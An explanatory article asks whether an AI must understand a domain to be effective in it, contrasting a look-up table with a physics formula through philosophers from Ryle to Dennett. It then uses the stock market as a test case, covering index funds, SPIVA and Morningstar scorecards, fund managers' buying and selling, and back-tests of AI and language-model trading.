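# Does an AI have to understand a domain to be effective in it?

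## What is the difference between understanding a domain and being competent in it?

Competence in a domain means reliably reaching a goal there, by whatever means. Understanding a domain means grasping how its parts depend on one another. A domain can be any bounded set of problems, such as chess, the care of patients with pneumonia or the US stock market. In people the two mostly go together, and schools and licensing bodies rely on this when they test what candidates can do and infer what they understand. The inference is less safe with machines. A pocket calculator does arithmetic without understanding numbers, and an index fund holds the shares of a published index in fixed proportions, which requires no judgment about any individual company. Philosophers have argued since the middle of the twentieth century about whether a program that performs well understands anything. The question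 matters in practice now that people use AI systems in medicine and law, because a system that has only stored good answers may fail when the cases change.

### Two programs that predict a fall

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, a review that draws on philosophy, cognitive science and computer science, pose the problem with two imaginary programs. Each program receives a number of seconds and returns the distance that an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP holds a table of observations: how far something fell in one second, in two seconds, and so on. EQUATION holds no observations. It computes a formula from Newtonian physics,

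d = ½gt²

where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the ground. On a certain test LOOK-UP gives the correct answer for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for 76%. The formula does worse because it leaves out the air. The table does better because somebody took its entries from real falls, in which the air had already done its work.

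Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who agree on every fact above but disagree about which program understands falling objects more deeply. Dr Benchmark chooses LOOK-UP, reasoning that performance on the test is at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode chooses EQUATION because its internal workings capture something about the process that produces the data, and thinks a test score is only indirect evidence of that. More testing would not settle the disagreement, which is about whether a score constitutes understanding or is only evidence of it. Much of the public debate over what AI systems understand is a similar disagreement.

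### What a system contains and what it can do

On a model-based account, understanding a domain means having the right internal structure, such as the right representations or algorithms. Dr Decode holds a view of this kind. So, in effect, do researchers who search a neural network for a "world model", meaning information inside the network that can be used to predict the effects of actions in its domain. On this account, EQUATION has understanding that LOOK-UP lacks, because it contains the relation between time and distance, while LOOK-UP contains only instances of that relation. This holds even if the two programs give identical answers, as they do when a test covers only times listed in the table and falls in which air hardly matters.

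It is hard to say which internal structure counts as understanding, and then to find it. Researchers usually infer what a network represents from its performance or from correlations, but Chen and colleagues warn that this evidence is indirect and the techniques sometimes unreliable. A system might also have the right structure and not use it. A student's brain might encode Newton's law of gravitation while the student repeatedly misapplies it, and few teachers would say that student understands the law. Understanding therefore also requires using the structure, which concedes something to the rival view.

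On the rival, ability-based account, understanding consists in what a system can do. This view has respected precursors. Ludwig Wittgenstein tied the meaning of a word to its use, so that a person understands "bottle" by using it properly. Behaviourists in psychology identified mental states with tendencies to behave in certain ways. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed judging machine intelligence by whether an observer could tell the machine from a person in a typed conversation.

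This account need not rank LOOK-UP above EQUATION, even though LOOK-UP scores higher, 83 to 76, because abilities extend beyond the cases already seen. Given a time of 2.5 seconds, which the table does not list, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing. A programmer could patch the table by averaging neighbouring rows, which gives about 31.9 metres using the formula's values (19.6 metres after two seconds, 44.1 after three). That is tolerable, but the patch does not work for times beyond the last row, because there is no later row to average. AI researchers reason in a similar way when they test a system on unfamiliar cases. If an image classifier misnames a familiar object because it was photographed from an odd angle, they tend to call that a failure of understanding.

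Still, nobody ever observes an ability in full. If EQUATION predicts well for objects dropped in a vacuum, it may understand falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. Further tests can rule out some descriptions of its ability, but any finite set of results will fit several. A system can also perform well by using a different ability from the one being tested. *Does Machine Understanding Require Consciousness?* (2022) describes Clever Hans, a horse with a reputation for arithmetic in the early twentieth century, who turned out to be getting the right answers by responding to involuntary cues in his trainer's body language.

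Exams raise the same problem in a milder form. Chen and colleagues cite a result that put GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023, within the top 10% on the American bar exam. Such a score is good evidence that a person understands the law, because people who reach it generally have the knowledge and flexibility that examiners want but cannot test directly. A program can reach the same score in a different way, so we need evidence other than a higher score to show that its result also indicates understanding.

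Many accounts mix the two approaches. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) sets three conditions for understanding a property of a target system. The agent must have an internal model that tracks real regularities in the target; stable "bridge principles" must connect the model to the target, so that states of one correspond to states of the other; and the model must support reliable prediction. Freeborn takes the test for a real regularity from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A pattern is real if some finite procedure describes the data more briefly than a complete list would and predicts data materially better than chance. By this definition, a table that only repeats its entries has no understanding, whether its accuracy is 83% or 100%, because it compresses nothing.

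One has to examine a trained system, not just its architecture, to tell whether it meets this definition. Freeborn points to 2017 experiments in which Zhang and colleagues showed that large neural networks could fit random labels perfectly, which is pure memorisation because random labels have no pattern to find. The same networks generalised well when the labels were real. An architecture that *can* work like LOOK-UP may therefore work more like EQUATION on data with some structure. Freeborn expects a mixture, a real but "fractured" understanding in which a system holds many locally reliable pieces and few general principles.

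### Does history matter, or experience?

Some philosophers think understanding also requires the right causal history. On their view, a network's "class 949" is a class of strawberries because strawberries appeared in the training pictures and the human labellers had strawberries in mind. Chen and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that knows a patient called Alex, and a second Alex whom it has never met but who would have left it in exactly the same internal state. It seems odd to say that the therapist understands the second Alex, but it would treat both women equally well, so the requirement is largely irrelevant to effectiveness. Causal history does still affect how competent a model becomes. For instance, developers who repeatedly train models on the output of other models can lose the connection to the original data and ruin the models' performance.

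The other requirement is felt experience. A mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is means that the girl hasn't felt it, even if she knows the word. The physicist Roger Penrose extends this requirement to understanding in general, which he says involves awareness in normal usage. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi (2026) reply in *Understanding without Consciousness* that this confuses grasping a meaning with consciously experiencing that grasp. There is no widely accepted way to measure experience, so the dispute may last. It doesn't affect the question of effectiveness, because two systems that behave the same way reach the same goals regardless of what either feels.

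### "What if things had been different?"

Philosophers often describe understanding as "seeing" or "grasping" how things are connected, but these metaphors don't help anyone test for it. Chen and colleagues report a more usable account from the philosopher of science James Woodward, who holds that the metaphors rest on the ability to answer questions of the form "what if things had been different?" A person who understands a system can say which changes in one part would affect another part and which would not.

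The two programs differ in which of these questions they can answer. If the fall had lasted twice as long, the formula would give four times the distance, because time is squared. If it had taken place on the Moon, where g is about 1.6, two seconds would give 3.2 metres instead of 19.6. If the object had been heavier, the distance would be the same, because the formula has no term for mass, and this is correct where there is no air. LOOK-UP can answer the question about a longer fall if both times are in its table, but it can't answer the one about the Moon.

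EQUATION's formula wrongly implies that using a feather or thickening the air would make no difference. Woodward's test therefore shows which changes a system can account for, rather than simply passing or failing it. A program with a term for air resistance could account for more changes. Philosophers mostly accept that understanding comes in degrees, and the range of changes a system can account for is one natural way to measure them. Another, which Chen and colleagues trace to Philip Kitcher, is to rank models by how basic their principles are. Newton's laws of motion are more basic than Kepler's laws of the planets, because one can derive Kepler's laws from Newton's.

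The test is relevant to both sides of the disagreement between Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode. It measures ability, since a system only has to give answers. But a store of past observations cannot supply those answers unless someone happens to have observed the altered situation. If a system does well over a wide range of such questions, there is at least a strong reason to look for a model inside it. The ability to say what would happen if things were different is therefore the best single sign that a system understands a domain, as opposed to performing well in it.

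Strictly speaking, EQUATION is false of everything that falls through air. Some philosophers conclude that understanding does not have to be true, because idealizations such as frictionless planes and perfectly rational agents help people understand real slopes and markets. Their opponents reply that the false parts of these idealizations never contribute to the understanding. Both sides can accept that the less accurate predictor may be the more informative one, as the two programs illustrate.

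### Ryle, Searle and Block

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew a similar distinction before the field of AI existed. In the 1940s, and most fully in his book *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he separated knowing *that* something is so from knowing *how* to do something. He was arguing against the belief that acting intelligently always means first consulting a theory and then applying it. Consulting a theory, he pointed out, is itself something that people do well or badly. If every intelligent act required a prior consultation, that consultation would require another before it, and nobody would ever act. Some intelligent action must therefore happen without prior theorising.

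Ryle thought know-how includes noticing one's slips and adjusting to new circumstances, so a performance can be reliable without being intelligent. A clock keeps good time and a trained seal does its tricks without a fault, but neither shows know-how in this sense. His regress argument shows that a skilled agent need not recite a theory to itself before it acts. It does not settle whether the agent uses some unspoken model while acting.

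John Searle's Chinese room, published in 1980, is the best-known argument that a machine could perform perfectly without understanding anything. Searle asks the reader to imagine a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of instructions. When a message in Chinese comes in, the person looks up the shapes of its characters in the book, copies out the shapes listed as the reply, and passes them back. To a Chinese speaker outside, the replies look like a native speaker's, but the person in the room still understands no Chinese. Since a computer also only manipulates symbols by rule, Searle concludes that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

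The standard answer to Searle's Chinese room argument, the systems reply, is that understanding might belong to the whole system of person, book and room, rather than to the person alone. Searle rejected this. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi agree with him that the room he described doesn't understand, though he would not have liked their reason, which is that the rulebook is too primitive to model how meanings relate to one another. They think a system with such a model could understand without being conscious. This shifts the dispute from symbols to what the symbols encode, which is also the issue Dr Decode raises.

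Searle's Chinese room argument assumes that the room is competent, so even if it succeeds, it doesn't rule out an effective machine. The argument is also too broad to help compare machines. EQUATION and LOOK-UP both follow formal rules, so if rule-following can never amount to understanding, neither program has any, and the difference between them remains unexplained.

Ned Block's 1981 example is narrower and better suited to this purpose. Block imagined a machine whose makers had stored every sensible conversation up to some fixed length. After each remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and types the next line. An observer could not distinguish it from an intelligent speaker, although it only retrieves stored text. Block inferred that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. His argument does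 not apply to other kinds of program, so it fits the intuition that something is wrong with look-up in particular.

No one could build Block's machine. If each of only twenty remarks allowed a thousand sensible continuations, it would have to store 10⁶⁰ conversations, more than there are atoms in the Earth. The example still shows that a machine could, in principle, behave as if it understood without understanding anything, but it also suggests that behaviour and understanding tend to go together in real machines. A device of feasible size that converses well on any subject cannot be working from a complete list, so it must use some shorter method to produce its replies. A shorter method that works is roughly what Freeborn means by having captured a real pattern.

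### Competence without comprehension

The distinction now usually goes by Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension." In *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine* (2012), an essay for The Atlantic, he credits Charles Darwin and Alan Turing with discovering it in two different fields. Natural selection produces eyes and wings without any grasp of optics or flight. In calculation, a "computer" before Turing's work was a person, often a woman with mathematical training, who worked out tables for navigation or gunnery. Turing divided the steps of this work into simpler ones until none required understanding. For instance, a clerk might confuse 99999999999 with 9999999999, but a longer series of simpler comparisons will tell them apart. A machine could then do the job without knowing what arithmetic is.

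Dennett gives examples of animals that behave competently without understanding why their behaviour works. *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (Dennett, 2009) describes the cuckoo chick, which pushes its host's eggs out of the nest. The chick will get more food as a result, but it doesn't need to know this. The caddis fly larva builds a sieve that catches food from the water. The sieve has features much like those of a lobster trap, and there are equally good reasons for them. The makers of lobster traps can mostly state their reasons, and one included them in a patent, but nobody had to think of the reasons for the sieve. Termites also build elaborate mounds with "no architect termite", as Dennett puts it in a line quoted in Tufts Now's *Why Are There Minds* (2017).

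Dennett concludes from cases like these that one should not attribute comprehension where competence can be explained without it. Clatterbuck (2018), in *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*, quotes this rule from Dennett's 2017 book and objects that such a rule depends on strong assumptions about what kinds of mind exist and how they evolved. The primatologist Frans de Waal instead thinks that if chimpanzees behave as people do, the simplest assumption is that similar psychological processes are behind it. Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, admits that this is appealing but keeps his rule, because across the living world comprehension is "almost always optional, not necessary". For software, his caution seems the better starting point, because de Waal's inference gets some support from the ancestry that chimpanzees share with people, and programs have no such ancestry.

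Dennett denies that there is any principled line above which true comprehension begins, so the slogan does not mean that comprehension is an extra ingredient that people have and machines lack. A computer's processor "sorta" understands addition, in his word, in the minimal sense that it reliably adds when commanded to. A chess program sorta understands that its queen is in danger. A small child sorta understands her own sentence "Daddy is a doctor", and Dennett says that he himself sorta understands E = mc². Engineers, like evolution, combine competences that involve very little understanding into larger ones that involve somewhat more, and at some level the parts deserve to be called comprehending. Dennett wrote in 2009 that as competence grows, it becomes less and less persuasive to insist that it contains no comprehension at all.

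His main argument for this is an analogy with life. Cells consist of molecules that are not alive, and the other abilities that living things need are built from parts that have no understanding, so he sees no reason for comprehension to be the one exception. Searle and Penrose think it is an exception. The analogy does not refute them, but they still have to explain what makes comprehension special. The analogy also cannot be used to determine how much comprehension a particular system has, which requires a test such as Woodward's, applied to a particular domain.

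### Three questions in one

Dennett also sorts creatures by how they come to act well. Darwinian creatures act on fixed instinct. Skinnerian creatures learn by trial and error. Popperian creatures can try out an action in an internal model before risking it in the world. Gregorian creatures, of whom humans may be the only full example, have many such models and can think about the models themselves. According to Clatterbuck, Dennett holds that a creature can use an internal model without comprehending it. She asks what then chooses among the model's outputs if the creature neither acts on them nor judges them. Dennett sketches an answer in which a quick feeling of attraction or disgust may rank the options in simple creatures. For example, a rat that falls ill after one meal will avoid the smell of that food from then on. He calls this "a cheap substitute for a more comprehending model",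 which an experimenter can easily fool.

Whether an AI has to understand a domain is several questions in one. The first is whether effectiveness requires a world model at all. A system acts through a policy, which is the written or learned rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. Some policies, such as the cuckoo chick's, appear to need no prediction of what the action will do.

A system that needs a model may not need an explanatory one. Kepler's laws predict where a planet will be next month, which is enough for a navigator who wants only the position of Mars. Newton's laws also explain why the planet will be there, and for that reason they cover moons and comets too. An explanatory model is still a model, so anyone who believes that effectiveness requires explanation must also believe that it requires a model, but the reverse does not follow.

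And does anyone need a shareable explanation, meaning an account of why an action or answer is right that people can follow, check and reuse? This question concerns the people around a system at least as much as the system itself. A network might contain an excellent explanatory model encoded in several billion numbers that nobody can read. By contrast, the lobster trap catches lobsters without containing any model of them, and people can read the reasons for its design in its patent.

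## Do people or machines that study the stock market beat an index fund?

The US stock market is a good domain for asking whether effectiveness requires a model, because people who study companies for a living compete there with index funds, which follow a rule that contains no model of any company. Economists have compared professionals' returns with those of the market since the 1930s. Over ten years or more, most professionals do worse than the index-fund rule. They may still understand something about companies, since one of the most detailed studies found that the same managers did better than chance at choosing shares to buy and worse than chance at choosing which to sell.

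### What an index fund does

An index is a published list of companies with a weight for each. The S&P 500, the usual benchmark for large American companies, weights about 500 of them by market value, which is roughly the share price times the number of shares. Copying those weights takes very little trading. If an index had only two companies, worth $60 billion and $40 billion, a fund with $1,000 would put $600 into the first and $400 into the second. If the first company's shares then rose by half, it would make up 69% of both the index ($90 billion of $130 billion) and the fund ($900 of $1,300), so the fund would not need to trade.

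The fund has to act when savers add or withdraw money, when dividends come in, and when the publisher replaces one company in the index with another. None of this requires a forecast. The fund benefits from judgments it doesn't have to make itself, because the publisher decides which companies qualify and other investors set the prices that determine the weights. It is also cheap to run. Swedroe, in *Active Management's Persistent Failure*, puts the annual charge of some broad index funds at a few hundredths of a percentage point, and at least one American fund charges nothing.

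### Sharpe's arithmetic

William Sharpe's *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991) divides the investors in a market into two groups. Passive investors hold every share in proportion to its market value, as a fund that tracks the whole market does. Active investors are everyone else.

Suppose the market returns 8% in a year. Passive investors earn 8% before costs, because they hold the market. The two groups together own the whole market, so together they also earn 8%. If passive investors own 40% of it, and A is the average return of the active investors, then

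0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × A = 8%

which makes A equal to 8% as well. Any other split between the groups gives the same answer. Now take off the fees. If the index fund charges 0.05% and the active funds charge 0.8%, the average passive dollar earns 7.95% and the average active dollar earns 7.2%. The gap looks small, but over 20 years at those rates $10,000 would grow to about $46,200 in the index fund and $40,200 in the average active fund.

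This argument holds however skilled the active investors are. If they all became twice as good at judging companies, together they would still own the same shares and earn the market's return minus costs. So the fact that the average manager trails an index fund is almost no evidence about whether managers understand companies.

The arithmetic also allows any one investor to beat the market. Half the active money might earn 10% before fees and the other half 6%. After fees, the better half would earn 9.2%, comfortably more than the index fund. Some money must trail the market for other money to beat it, but the same people could win each year, which would be a reason to credit them with skill.

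Sharpe's assumptions don't hold exactly in real markets. The financial economist Lasse Pedersen pointed out in 2018 that index funds must trade when companies issue shares or join an index, and that active investors can profit from trading with them. Active mutual funds, which pool the money of many savers, are also only one group of active investors. As a class, they could beat the market if households trading for themselves lost enough to them.

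### The record of households and funds

Ganti (2026), in *Measuring the Managers*, traces the study of forecasters' records back to Alfred Cowles, who concluded in 1933 that even the best records were probably the result of chance. In 1968, Michael Jensen compared the returns of 115 American mutual funds from 1945 to 1964 with the returns expected from each fund's exposure to market movements. This adjustment matters because a fund full of risky shares will usually beat the index in a rising market even if its manager has no skill. The average fund earned about 1.1 percentage points a year less than expected after expenses, and about 0.4 points less before them.

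Households did worse the more they traded. Brad Barber and Terrance Odean, in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), followed 66,465 households with accounts at a large discount broker from 1991 to 1996. Over that period the market returned 17.9% a year, the average household earned 16.4%, and the households that traded most earned 11.4%. Before trading costs there was little difference between frequent and infrequent traders, so the frequent traders earned less mainly because they paid more in commissions and dealing costs. These were amateurs with small accounts, though, so we can't infer from their results how professionals do.

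The longest-running tally of professionals' results is SPIVA, a scorecard that S&P Dow Jones Indices, the publisher of the S&P 500, has issued since 2002. The company earns money from its indices, including through funds that track them, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Edwards explains the method in *SPIVA By the Numbers*. S&P lists every active fund on sale at the start of a period, then counts how many survived to the end and beat their benchmark. It counts every other fund as a loser, including those that closed or merged. Leaving those funds out would make the industry's record look better, since poor performers are the most likely to close, although a fund can also close while it is ahead of its benchmark.

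In 2025, 79% of active funds that invest in large US companies trailed the S&P 500, their fourth-worst year of the 25 that S&P has measured. A single year can mislead, because the share varies widely: it was 45% in 2007 and 87% in 2014, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA U.S. Year-End 2024*. A majority beat the index in only three years, 2005, 2007 and 2009. The first half of 2026 was easier for these funds because smaller companies did much better than large ones, and managers could gain by holding some of them. Even so, Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026), in *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026*, report that 67% of the large-cap funds trailed over those six months.

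Morningstar, a company that rates funds, provides a useful check because it compares active funds with index funds that people can buy, after those index funds' fees. Its *US Active/Passive Barometer* (Armour, Gorbatikov and Kowara, 2026) reports how many active funds survived and beat the average of their passive rivals. The table below compares its figures for "large-blend" funds, which hold large companies without favouring either cheap or fast-growing ones, with S&P's figures for all large-cap funds. S&P's ten-year figure is from the *SPIVA® Institutional Scorecard* (Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty), its 15-year figure is from *The Data on Active Large Cap Underperformance* (2025), and its 20-year figure is from Swedroe, an investment writer who favours index funds.

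| Period to the end of 2025 | S&P: large-cap funds that closed or trailed the S&P 500 | Morningstar: large-blend funds that closed or trailed index funds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 79% | 68% |
| 3 years | 67% | 76% |
| 5 years | 89% | 76% |
| 10 years | 86% | 92% |
| 15 years | 90% (to the end of 2024) | 96% |
| 20 years | 95% (all US share funds, against the broader S&P 1500) | 94% |

The two publishers differ by several points in most rows but agree on the main result, so S&P's interest in selling indices can't explain it. In both columns, funds are much less likely to beat the index over ten years than over one, partly because many funds don't survive. According to Swedroe, only 47% of US share funds lasted the full 20 years.

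Active funds sometimes beat the index, but the choice of benchmark can be the reason. InvestmentNews' *Active managers stumble again in 2025 as large caps dominate* (2026) reports that only 41% of funds that buy small companies trailed S&P's small-company index. Armour and colleagues compared small-company funds with their passive rivals and found that only 38% won that year. S&P's index rose just 6%, which a manager who had put some money into larger companies would have found easy to beat. On the other hand, 60% of the active funds that buy cheap large companies beat index funds of the same kind in 2025, though only 10% had done so over 20 years.

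### Before fees, and in dollars

Fees explain only part of why most funds trail the index. Ganti and colleagues find that 86% of large-cap mutual funds trailed the S&P 500 after fees over the ten years to 2025, and 78% trailed it before fees. The before-fee figure covers fewer funds, so the difference between the two isn't purely the effect of fees. For accounts managed for pension funds and other institutions, the figures were 87% after fees and 82% before. The managers of these accounts report their own results and choose whether to do so, which ought to make their performance look better than it was.

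Sharpe's arithmetic shows that active investors earn the market's return on average before costs. Four-fifths of the funds can still trail the market, because his average is over dollars and the scorecards count funds. Suppose a market consists of ten companies of equal size, and that in one year nine return nothing and the tenth returns 80%. The index returns 8%. If every fund picks three of the ten at random, 70% of them will miss the winner and earn nothing, while the other 30% earn about 27%. The average is still 8%, but most of the funds have trailed the index without charging fees or making mistakes. Large-cap funds can also trail the S&P 500 because they buy stocks outside it, and because dealing costs reduce their returns even before fees.

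Ganti reports that 82.5% of "large-cap core" funds trailed the S&P 500 in 2025, when the index returned 17.9%. The average fund returned 14.3%, but the average dollar in these funds returned 19.7%, because the biggest funds did well. Most of the money may therefore have beaten the index even though most of the funds trailed it. So "79% of funds trailed" doesn't mean that active investors earned less than the index. But one year is weak evidence, and over ten years the average dollar in Morningstar's large-blend funds earned 13.2% a year, against 14.5% in the index funds.

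Fees make a large difference in some categories of funds. Among mutual funds that buy small, fast-growing companies, 66% trailed their index over ten years after fees, but only 44% did before fees. If skill explains the better results before fees, the managers kept most of the gain as fees.

### Telling skill from luck

With thousands of funds, some will beat the market for years by luck alone. Eugene Fama and Kenneth French estimated how many in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (2010), using American funds from 1984 to 2006. They subtracted each fund's average advantage or disadvantage from its returns, which gave them imaginary funds with the same ups and downs as the real ones but no skill. They then built 10,000 alternative histories by drawing months at random, and looked at how well the luckiest funds did in each.

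If real managers had skill, the best real funds should have done better than the best skill-less ones. After costs they mostly didn't, so few managers seem to have had enough skill to cover their costs. Before costs, the best funds did somewhat better than luck predicts and the worst did somewhat worse, which suggests that some managers can pick shares and some are reliably bad at it. Fama and French's result is therefore compatible with a good deal of understanding among managers, but it suggests that savers are unlikely to profit from that understanding by buying an ordinary fund.

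A cruder test is whether funds that do well keep doing well. In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues found that of the 334 large-cap funds in the top half of their category in 2021, 15 (4.5%) were in the top half in each of the next four years. If a coin toss had decided each fund's half every year, about 21 (6.25%) would have been.

One result in the same report points the other way. Of the funds in the top half in 2023, 49% stayed there through 2025, about twice the 25% expected by chance. This might be skill, but it may also be that the same kinds of shares did well three years running, which kept the funds that favoured them on top. The longer comparison supports the second explanation. Of the large-cap funds in the bottom quarter over the three years to 2022, 49% were in the top quarter over the next three, while only 6% of those in the top quarter stayed there.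 A change in which kinds of shares did well seems a much more likely cause of this reversal than a change in the managers' abilities.

S&P's analysts conclude that when active managers win, the cause tends to be luck rather than skill. That goes a little beyond their data. They argue, for instance, that if results were random, half of the funds that won over one five-year period would win again in the next, and that fewer do. For large-cap funds the figure was 40%. But a quarter of those winners had closed, merged or changed style, and S&P counted them as failing to repeat. Among the rest, 53% won again. That is close to the half S&P would expect from chance, but it isn't the shortfall S&P reports.

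A fund's annual return is a crude measure of what its managers know, because it mixes the results of hundreds of good and bad decisions with the effect of investors favoring certain kinds of company. It helps to look at the decisions one at a time.

### The same managers, buying and selling

*Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2021) examines 783 professionally managed portfolios, worth $573 million on average. Its data covers every holding and trade from January 2000 to March 2016, including 2.4 million purchases and 2 million sales. Most managers worked for a single large client, such as a pension fund. Nearly all chose shares by studying accounts, talking to company executives and forming a judgment; only 22 portfolios followed quantitative rules.

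The clever part is the comparison. When a manager bought a share, the researchers asked what would have happened if she had spent the same money on a company picked at random from those she already held. When she sold one, they asked what would have happened if she had sold a random holding instead. Both alternatives were open to her on the day, and neither requires any knowledge. If R stands for the return over the following period, then the value that each decision added is

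- for a purchase, R(share bought) − R(average holding)
- for a sale, R(average holding) − R(share sold)

A manager has made a good sale if the share then does worse than the rest of her portfolio, so a positive number is good in both cases. The researchers also adjusted for known sources of return, such as a company's size and whether its share price had recently risen, so that managers got no credit just for taking more risk.

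Over the following year, the shares that managers bought did better than a random purchase by about 1.2 percentage points. The shares they sold also did better than a random sale, by about 0.8 points, so the managers would have done better by selling at random. Each result is at least four times its margin of statistical error, so neither is likely to be chance. The pattern remained when the researchers varied the test in many ways, for instance by leaving out small companies or the first week after each trade. With a stricter adjustment for the type of company, both effects fell to about half a point.

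The study found that the same managers were skilled at buying shares but not at selling them. Both decisions call for the same kind of knowledge, since each depends on a forecast of how a share will do. The researchers' interviews suggest that the managers were barely trying when they sold. One told them that selling "is simply a cash raising exercise for the next buying idea."

The trading data fits this. Managers were more than 50% more likely to sell their best and worst recent performers than shares that had done slightly better or worse than average. Recent returns are the easiest thing to see on a trading screen, but managers paid little attention to them when buying. A manager's sales lost almost 1.8 percentage points a year in the periods when she was most likely to sell these best and worst performers, and nothing when she was least likely to.

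The most persuasive evidence comes from the days when a company announces its earnings, when managers who own its shares have to think about them. Sales made on those days did more than 1.5 percentage points a year better than other sales, and they beat the random rule. Purchases made on those days were no better than usual. This suggests that the managers are able to sell well when something draws their attention to a share.

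These findings may not apply to other managers, because this group was unusually successful and perhaps unusually skilled, beating its benchmarks by an average of 2.6 percentage points a year. The data also came from Inalytics, where Di Mascio works. The firm sells this sort of analysis to investors, so it benefits from a finding that managers lose money without noticing. But the main objection to the scorecards, that they can't separate managers' knowledge from the kinds of stock that happened to do well, is much weaker here. These managers do know something about companies, but they do worse than random choice whenever they stop using that knowledge, like the student who knows Newton's law and misapplies it.

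### Machines with real money

There are many reports of computers investing better than people, but most describe back-tests, in which researchers run a strategy on old prices to see what it would have earned. Live results, which come from funds that traded with real money at the time, are much rarer. They are also much stronger evidence, because a fund can't go back and change its trades after seeing how the year turned out.

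The best-known early attempt at an AI-run fund for ordinary savers was the AI Powered Equity ETF, which opened in October 2017 and used IBM's Watson to read company reports and news and choose American shares. Over its first five years it fell well behind the S&P 500, even though Watson read far more than any human analyst can. This was one fund using the technology of the 2010s, so its results are weak evidence about how the systems of 2026 would perform.

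Renaissance Technologies, a firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, has a very different live record. Gregory Zuckerman, in *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), calculates that the firm's Medallion fund earned about 66% a year before fees and 39% after fees from 1988 to 2018. Medallion traded by computer on statistical patterns in prices, across shares and other markets, and its staff didn't need to know why a pattern existed to trade on it. Luck can't plausibly explain 30 years of such returns. So machines can beat an index fund, as Sharpe's arithmetic allows, but Medallion is an extreme exception. The firm limited the fund's size and closed it to outsiders, which suggests that only a limited amount of money could be traded profitably on the patterns.

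### Back-tests and hindsight

*The Shadow Price of "Public" Information* (deHaan, Lee, Liu and Noh, 2025) back-tested an "AI analyst", a machine-learning program that used only public information to adjust the portfolios of real American mutual funds from 1990 to 2020. The funds' managers beat a benchmark of similar risk by about $2.8 million a quarter in the average fund. The program's adjustments would have added another $17.1 million a quarter and improved on the results of 93% of the managers.

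Those managers couldn't have done this, because nobody in 1990 had the method or the computing power. Nor could they all have done it at once. The program's gains come at the expense of whoever is on the other side of its trades, and if every fund had owned a copy, they would all have tried to buy the same shares and pushed up the price. The study measures how much usable information people failed to extract from public documents, and it suggests that human analysts understood their companies less well than they could have. It isn't evidence that a program could earn such returns today, when competitors have similar programs.

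Language models are hard to test on past markets because their training data may include what happened. A model trained in 2025 was trained on text about the crash of March 2020 and the recovery that followed. If a researcher asks it to trade through 2020 as if it didn't know this, a good result might show skill or just memory. *The Memorization Problem*, by Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu (2025), showed that models could recall exact past values of economic and financial series, and that telling them to ignore anything after a certain date didn't prevent this. Hiding names and dates didn't reliably help either, because the models could often work them out from context. Testing a model only on days after its training data ends avoids the problem, but it leaves a short record, and short records in the stock market are mostly noise.

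Trading strategies built on language models have held up badly, even though the models may have benefited from memory. Many early papers reported that such a strategy beat the market, often on a handful of famous companies over a few months. Choosing a few shares that everyone already knows have done well is a form of hindsight, and it can make almost any strategy look intelligent. Weixian Waylon Li and colleagues (2025) built a testing system called FINSABER to test these results more fairly. They ran the strategies on more than 100 shares over two decades, including companies that later disappeared from the market, and most of the reported advantage went away. The strategies took too little risk when the market was rising, so they earned less than somebody who simply held the shares, and too much risk when it was falling, so they suffered heavy losses.

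### Chatbots with tomorrow's newspaper

Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026) uses a game to test what a chatbot can do with the news. Each player sees a front page of the Wall Street Journal one trading day early, with any mention of market moves blacked out. The player then bets on whether the S&P 500 and 30-year US government bonds will rise or fall, and may borrow to bet many times their wealth. Each of the 15 rounds uses a real day from a different year between 2008 and 2022.

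Elm Wealth, an investment firm, had earlier given the game to 120 people with financial training and staked them $50 each. They broke even on average, and about one in six went bust. Five very successful professional traders turned a notional $1 million into $2.3 million on average. In 2026 the firm gave the same days to four chatbots, which played ten times each. Claude finished with $2.6 million on average and ChatGPT with $1.5 million, while Grok roughly broke even and Gemini lost half its money. More powerful versions of Claude and ChatGPT reached $3.3 million and $2.8 million.

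Elm Wealth has only thin evidence for its conclusion that Claude and ChatGPT guessed the market's direction about as well as the experts. The standard version of Claude was right 61% of the time, or on about 18 of the 30 bets in a game, and coin tosses would do at least that well in nearly one game in five. The more powerful version was right 68% of the time, which coin tosses would match in about one game in 20. Playing the game ten times adds little evidence, because the days were always the same and the models tended to make similar bets. The experts were only five professionals, who played in an earlier round rather than against the models.

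The chatbots may also have benefited from hindsight, because all 15 days fall in a period that they had read about in training. Elm Wealth told them to use only general knowledge and reasoning, with no market data, and monitored the reasoning of every model but Grok. Lopez-Lira and his co-authors found this kind of safeguard inadequate. However, a model that remembered the days would be right almost every time, and on three of the 15 days all four chatbots, on average, bet the wrong way on shares. That seems to rule out full recall of the period, though a vaguer memory of how a crisis turned out might still have helped.

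The game can't show that chatbots beat an index fund, because its players get the newspaper early and real investors don't. Based on the daily returns the firm lists, someone who held the S&P 500 through those 15 days without borrowing would have lost about 5%. Some of the players did much better.

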